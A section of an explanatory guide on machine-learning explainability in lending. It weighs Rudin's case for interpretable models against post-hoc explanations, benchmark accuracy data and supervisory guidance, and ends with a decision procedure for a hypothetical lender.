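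## Choosing between an interpretable model, a post-hoc explanation and other evidence

A lender that has to test every claim in its letters might find it easier to use a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it should use such a model whenever the stakes are high, and that explaining an unreadable model afterwards is no substitute.

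### Rudin's argument

If an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it would be a readable model that did the same job, and the lender could discard the complex one. An explanation that doesn't always match is wrong about some people. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten. Rudin concludes that someone who can't tell which people these are can't trust the explanation or the model it describes.

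An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The linear model depended on race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, except insofar as race is correlated with age and criminal history. Those correlations would be enough for a model that does use race to imitate COMPAS's scores.

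Some of Rudin's objections are more practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If each fact has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. With three facts, about 3% would. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account separately. Many judges may not know about this omission, which anyone could see in a readable model.

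Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that a problem may have many models of roughly equal accuracy, called the "Rashomon set", so developers can look for an interpretable one among them.

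### Whether an occasional error matters

The argument about perfect fidelity works against a global surrogate, which tries to copy a whole model, but less well against a single claim. The made-up lender could write, "We would have refused you even if your debt payments had been below 40% of your income." This is entirely true of its model and much shorter than the formula, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. Rudin has a separate objection to explanations that leave out too much, and a true claim can still be useless if it doesn't answer the question. In one example, the heat map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one for why it might show a flute.

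Explanations that are wrong 10% of the time may be tolerable for debugging, or for debating the lender's general policy, but not for a refused applicant, who can't tell whether the explanation in her letter is wrong. The lender can check by testing each letter's explanation on the model before sending it.

Rudin's argument therefore rules out untested explanations given to individuals, but not explanations used for debugging or specific claims that the lender has tested. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that critics call post-hoc explanations "mere rationalisations", though it disputes their conclusion. The phrase is a fair description of an explanation that nobody has compared with the model. For bias and safety, a bigger difficulty than fidelity is that even a perfectly faithful explanation of one decision gives little information about the others.

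### Models that people can read

An additive model extends the traditional scorecard by replacing fixed points with curves:

score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(credit history) + …

Each f is a curve that anyone can plot, so the lender can read off exactly how many points an applicant's income earned. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that learns its curves from boosted trees, as *FlagGAM* (2026) explains. Boosted trees are small decision trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

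The curves are the model's own calculation, so they have perfect fidelity. But the lender still has to choose which reasons to call the principal ones. Even with a two-line scorecard, the CFPB's two methods gave different principal reasons for the same applicant.

An additive model can't use inputs in combination. In the earlier example, a lender's city renters and rural homeowners were all women, its city homeowners and rural renters were all men, and a model refused every woman by combining housing with location. No additive model of those two inputs could refuse all the women and accept all the men. The scores of a city renter and a rural homeowner must add up to the same total as those of a city homeowner and a rural renter, because each pair contains both locations and both kinds of housing. But if both women scored below the pass mark and both men reached it, the women's total would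 be lower than the men's.

The same restriction also rules out legitimate combinations of inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate. Developers can add terms for pairs of inputs, but each added term gives people more to read.

A rule list is even simpler. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. The program that produced it, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

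share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The list is short enough to memorise, but that doesn't make it fair. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested and that a 19-year-old woman with no record won't, though a reader can at least see this immediately and object.

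Interpretable models take more work to build. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, and Rudin concedes that many organisations lack people with the right training. Companies that sell secret models also have little reason to replace them with a rule that anyone could copy.

### Inputs that can push only one way

A lender can instead keep a complex model and constrain it so that, for example, a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. This would rule out absurd results like the one in Cheon and colleagues' study, where a model would have approved one applicant only if her income fell. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much such constraints reduce accuracy, using three popular programs for boosted trees. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier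 than a random non-defaulter. The Brier score measures errors in the predicted probabilities.

| Dataset | Size | Inputs constrained | Average loss of AUC | Average worsening of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
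| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The German result is uncertain because the test set had only 300 people. The Polish results show the risk of constraining dozens of inputs without checking the predicted probabilities, which a lender may use to set interest rates.

These constraints guarantee only a direction. A person still can't read the model, and an applicant who moves in the right direction may not move far enough to be approved. The made-up lender's formula satisfies the constraints, but it would refuse the applicant again if she reduced her debts and changed nothing else.

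### Facts that are enough for the outcome

A formal explanation leaves the model as it is and gives the applicant a minimal set of facts about her that guarantee the outcome, whatever the other facts are. Huang and Marques-Silva based their idea of a relevant input on these minimal sets.

The made-up applicant has A = 0 and B = 0. If A stays at 0, her score can only be 600 or 640, so high debt payments are enough for a refusal. If B stays at 0, her score can only be 600 or 660, so a short credit history is also enough. The lender could tell her that either fact alone would have led to a refusal, so she has to change both to be approved. Unlike SHAP, the formal explanation needs no reference group and doesn't rank the two facts.

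The guarantee comes from a mathematical proof that covers every combination of inputs. For a large model, the proof may take too long to find. Because the proof also covers combinations that no real applicant has, the set may include facts that make no difference in practice. If the model has hundreds of inputs, the set may contain dozens of facts, which is too many for a letter. The lender may also have many such sets to choose from. Anchors uses sampling to search for similar conditions, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee.

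### How much accuracy a readable model costs

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, which hold data in rows and columns like a lender's records. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. There could still be a difference on average, and a larger comparison did find one.

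*TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark that developers keep adding to. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce its rankings of 99 methods on 51 datasets, to promote their own method. The ratings use Elo, the chess rating system, and the last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, averaged across the datasets.

| Method | Can people read it? | Elo | Error the best method would remove |
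|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes, if it has few inputs | 988 | 33.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes, one curve at a time | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The first three rows are for tuned versions that combine several models. A single tuned explainable boosting machine, which is easier to read, scored 1,220.

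On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 157 points means that LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 71% of datasets. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, and judging by the last column, LightGBM's wins were modest on average. Its lead was much bigger (365 points) on the 13 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, so it is presumably smaller than 157 points on tasks like predicting default.

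Kumo-Tabular's lead is harder to dismiss. It should beat the explainable boosting machine on 98% of datasets, and cutting an error by a fifth is like raising an AUC from 0.80 to 0.84. Tabular foundation models like this one are trained in advance on huge numbers of datasets, many of them artificial. They then read a table of past cases with known outcomes and predict new ones without further training. An applicant's score would therefore depend on which earlier borrowers the lender put in the table, and the lender would have to explain that too.

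These models didn't exist when Rudin wrote, and they are the best evidence against the claim that complexity gains little on structured data. Rudin would object that a benchmark's data are fixed, so nobody can do what the team in New York did and improve the data after reading the model. That is reasonable, but a lender could also correct its data after reading a simple model, then train a complex one on the corrected data.

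Readable models are improving too. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces models in which the curve for an input's effect can differ between groups of cases. For classification, this closed a median of 31% of the gap between ordinary additive models and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers found no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably indicate which method would do best, so a lender has to try several on its own records.

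Complex models are clearly more accurate than interpretable ones on images, as Rudin accepts, and on free text. In lending, an interpretable model is probably only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, but a lender shouldn't assume that there is no difference. Applicants bear part of any loss in accuracy, because a less accurate model rejects more people who would have repaid.

### When reading the model doesn't help

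Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of an interpretable model. In preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants had a model with two inputs and others had one with eight, though both models made nearly the same predictions. Only some participants could see how their model calculated its answer.

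People who could see the workings of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

The participants were members of the public guessing prices, and a trained loan officer might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a readable model will help staff catch its errors case by case. It isn't evidence against reading the model beforehand, with plenty of time, which is how a doctor could have spotted the dangerous rule about asthma and pneumonia. It also has no bearing on whether a letter to an applicant is true.

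A model's size also affects whether people can understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, and they warn that supervisors may struggle even with models that count as interpretable. Each curve in an explainable boosting machine with 300 inputs may be clear, but nobody can keep all 300 in mind.

### What the Financial Stability Institute would allow

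Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of current explanation techniques in a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. The explanations these techniques produce may not match the model's decision, may change drastically after a small change in the data, and may not hold for a wider population. There is no generally accepted measure of whether they are correct or complete, and misleading ones can look plausible.

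The paper suggests that supervisors could, in principle, require interpretable models for critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative explanations of models that aren't interpretable. But it also recommends that they recognise a trade-off. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model was "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could let the bank use it even though it didn't fully meet the standard for explainability. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky it was to use the model for that purpose.

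In return, the bank would need safeguards:

- frequent tests, including by third parties, of whether the model's outputs remain stable;
- continuous monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight;
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions;
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if it performs badly, where mistakes could seriously harm the bank or its customers.

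Models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold would face tighter limits. Supervisors might allow them only for some kinds of risk, or set a stricter floor on the capital requirements they produce.

Rudin's two proposals are closer to this than the article's title suggests. The stronger would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Both would permit a complex model that performs better. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes problem that required such a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect such cases and worry about losing the benefits. Bordt and colleagues, who favour interpretable models where interests conflict, also acknowledge that requiring them might impede innovation.

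The bigger difference is whom the rules protect. Stability tests and circuit breakers protect the bank and its customers in general, but a refused applicant can't learn from them why the bank refused her. A model can be stable and still wrongly refuse the same people every day. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that existing guidelines on model risk don't explicitly cover what a firm owes to customers affected by a model, and think they should. A bank should not treat a supervisor's waiver as permission to send vague refusal letters, because the duty to give reasons comes from other laws.

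### A decision procedure

The following steps combine Rudin's preference for readable models with the comparison that the Financial Stability Institute's paper asks for.

1. Write down each duty, who will rely on the evidence, and what must be true for the lender to have met it.
2. Build a simple model first, then more complicated ones, and measure what each step gains on new applicants. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends this approach, with additive models as an intermediate step.
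3. Before seeing the results, decide how big a gain would justify a model that nobody can read. Use the simplest model that comes within that margin of the best.
4. If only a complex model is good enough, use post-hoc methods to find possible reasons, and test every claim in every letter on the model.
5. Whichever model wins, collect direct evidence about bias and safety.
6. If the lender still can't meet one of its duties, restrict what the model decides or stop using it.

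The table applies these steps to the five main duties.

| Duty | What must be true | Evidence that can show it | Is a post-hoc explanation enough? | If nothing available is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusal | The stated factors were the principal ones in this decision | The calculation of a readable model, or reruns with the stated factors changed | It helps, and may suffice once the lender has tested its claims | Use a readable model, or have an officer decide afresh and give her own reasons |
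| Ability to contest | The applicant or her adviser can find an error or dispute a rule | Her data, the rule, the lender's grounds for it, and answers to her own "what if" questions | It helps to locate an error but fails to justify the rule | Offer a review by someone who can reverse the decision without relying on the score |
| Recourse | The stated changes would reverse the decision, and she can make them | A rerun with all the changes made, and a promise to honour the result for a stated period | A tested counterfactual suffices with that promise; an attribution fails | Tell her that no change within her power would work, and still give the reasons |
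| Absence of bias | No group does worse without a sufficient justification | Outcomes and errors by group, matched tests, and a search for fairer models | It fails as proof but helps to find the source of a gap | Change the model, or stop using it if the gap remains unjustified |
| Safety | Harmful outcomes stay below a set limit in the conditions of use | Enough trials on new cases, studies of the people who use the output, and monitoring | It fails as proof but helps to find shortcuts | Restrict the model to uses with adequate evidence, or don't use it |

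The made-up lender can meet the duty to give reasons by reading its formula, which also shows that the applicant needs both changes. To let her contest the decision, it must also give her the data on her file and its evidence that people with debt payments above 40% of their income default more often. The formula is as readable as a model can be, but it approves 40% of men and 20% of women. To reduce this bias, the lender should replace the debt rule with a check on rent payments, which would produce the same number of equally reliable loans and cut the gap from 20 points to 8. For safety, it could count how many borrowers get into difficulty with loans they couldn't afford, which no explanation of a refusal would help it do.

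Now suppose the lender tests its simple rule against two more complicated models on 10,000 new applicants. At the same default rate, it could approve 3,000 people with the simple rule, 3,300 with an additive model and 3,350 with a complex one. The lender had decided in advance to accept an unreadable model only if it allowed at least 100 extra loans. The complex model allows only 50 more than the additive model, so the lender chooses the additive one.

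If the complex model had approved 3,800 applicants, rejecting the model would have denied 500 people a loan. The lender could then let the complex model approve applications and pass the rest to the additive model, as the health insurer in Buijsman's example passes unclear claims to its staff. But anyone the lender refused would have failed both models. American lenders must give reasons from both stages when a score sends an application to further review, and a European lender would have to describe the whole procedure it applied. The lender would therefore still need to test its explanations of the complex model for each person it refused. If it couldn't find reasons that passed the test, it would have to use the additive model alone and make 500 fewer loans.
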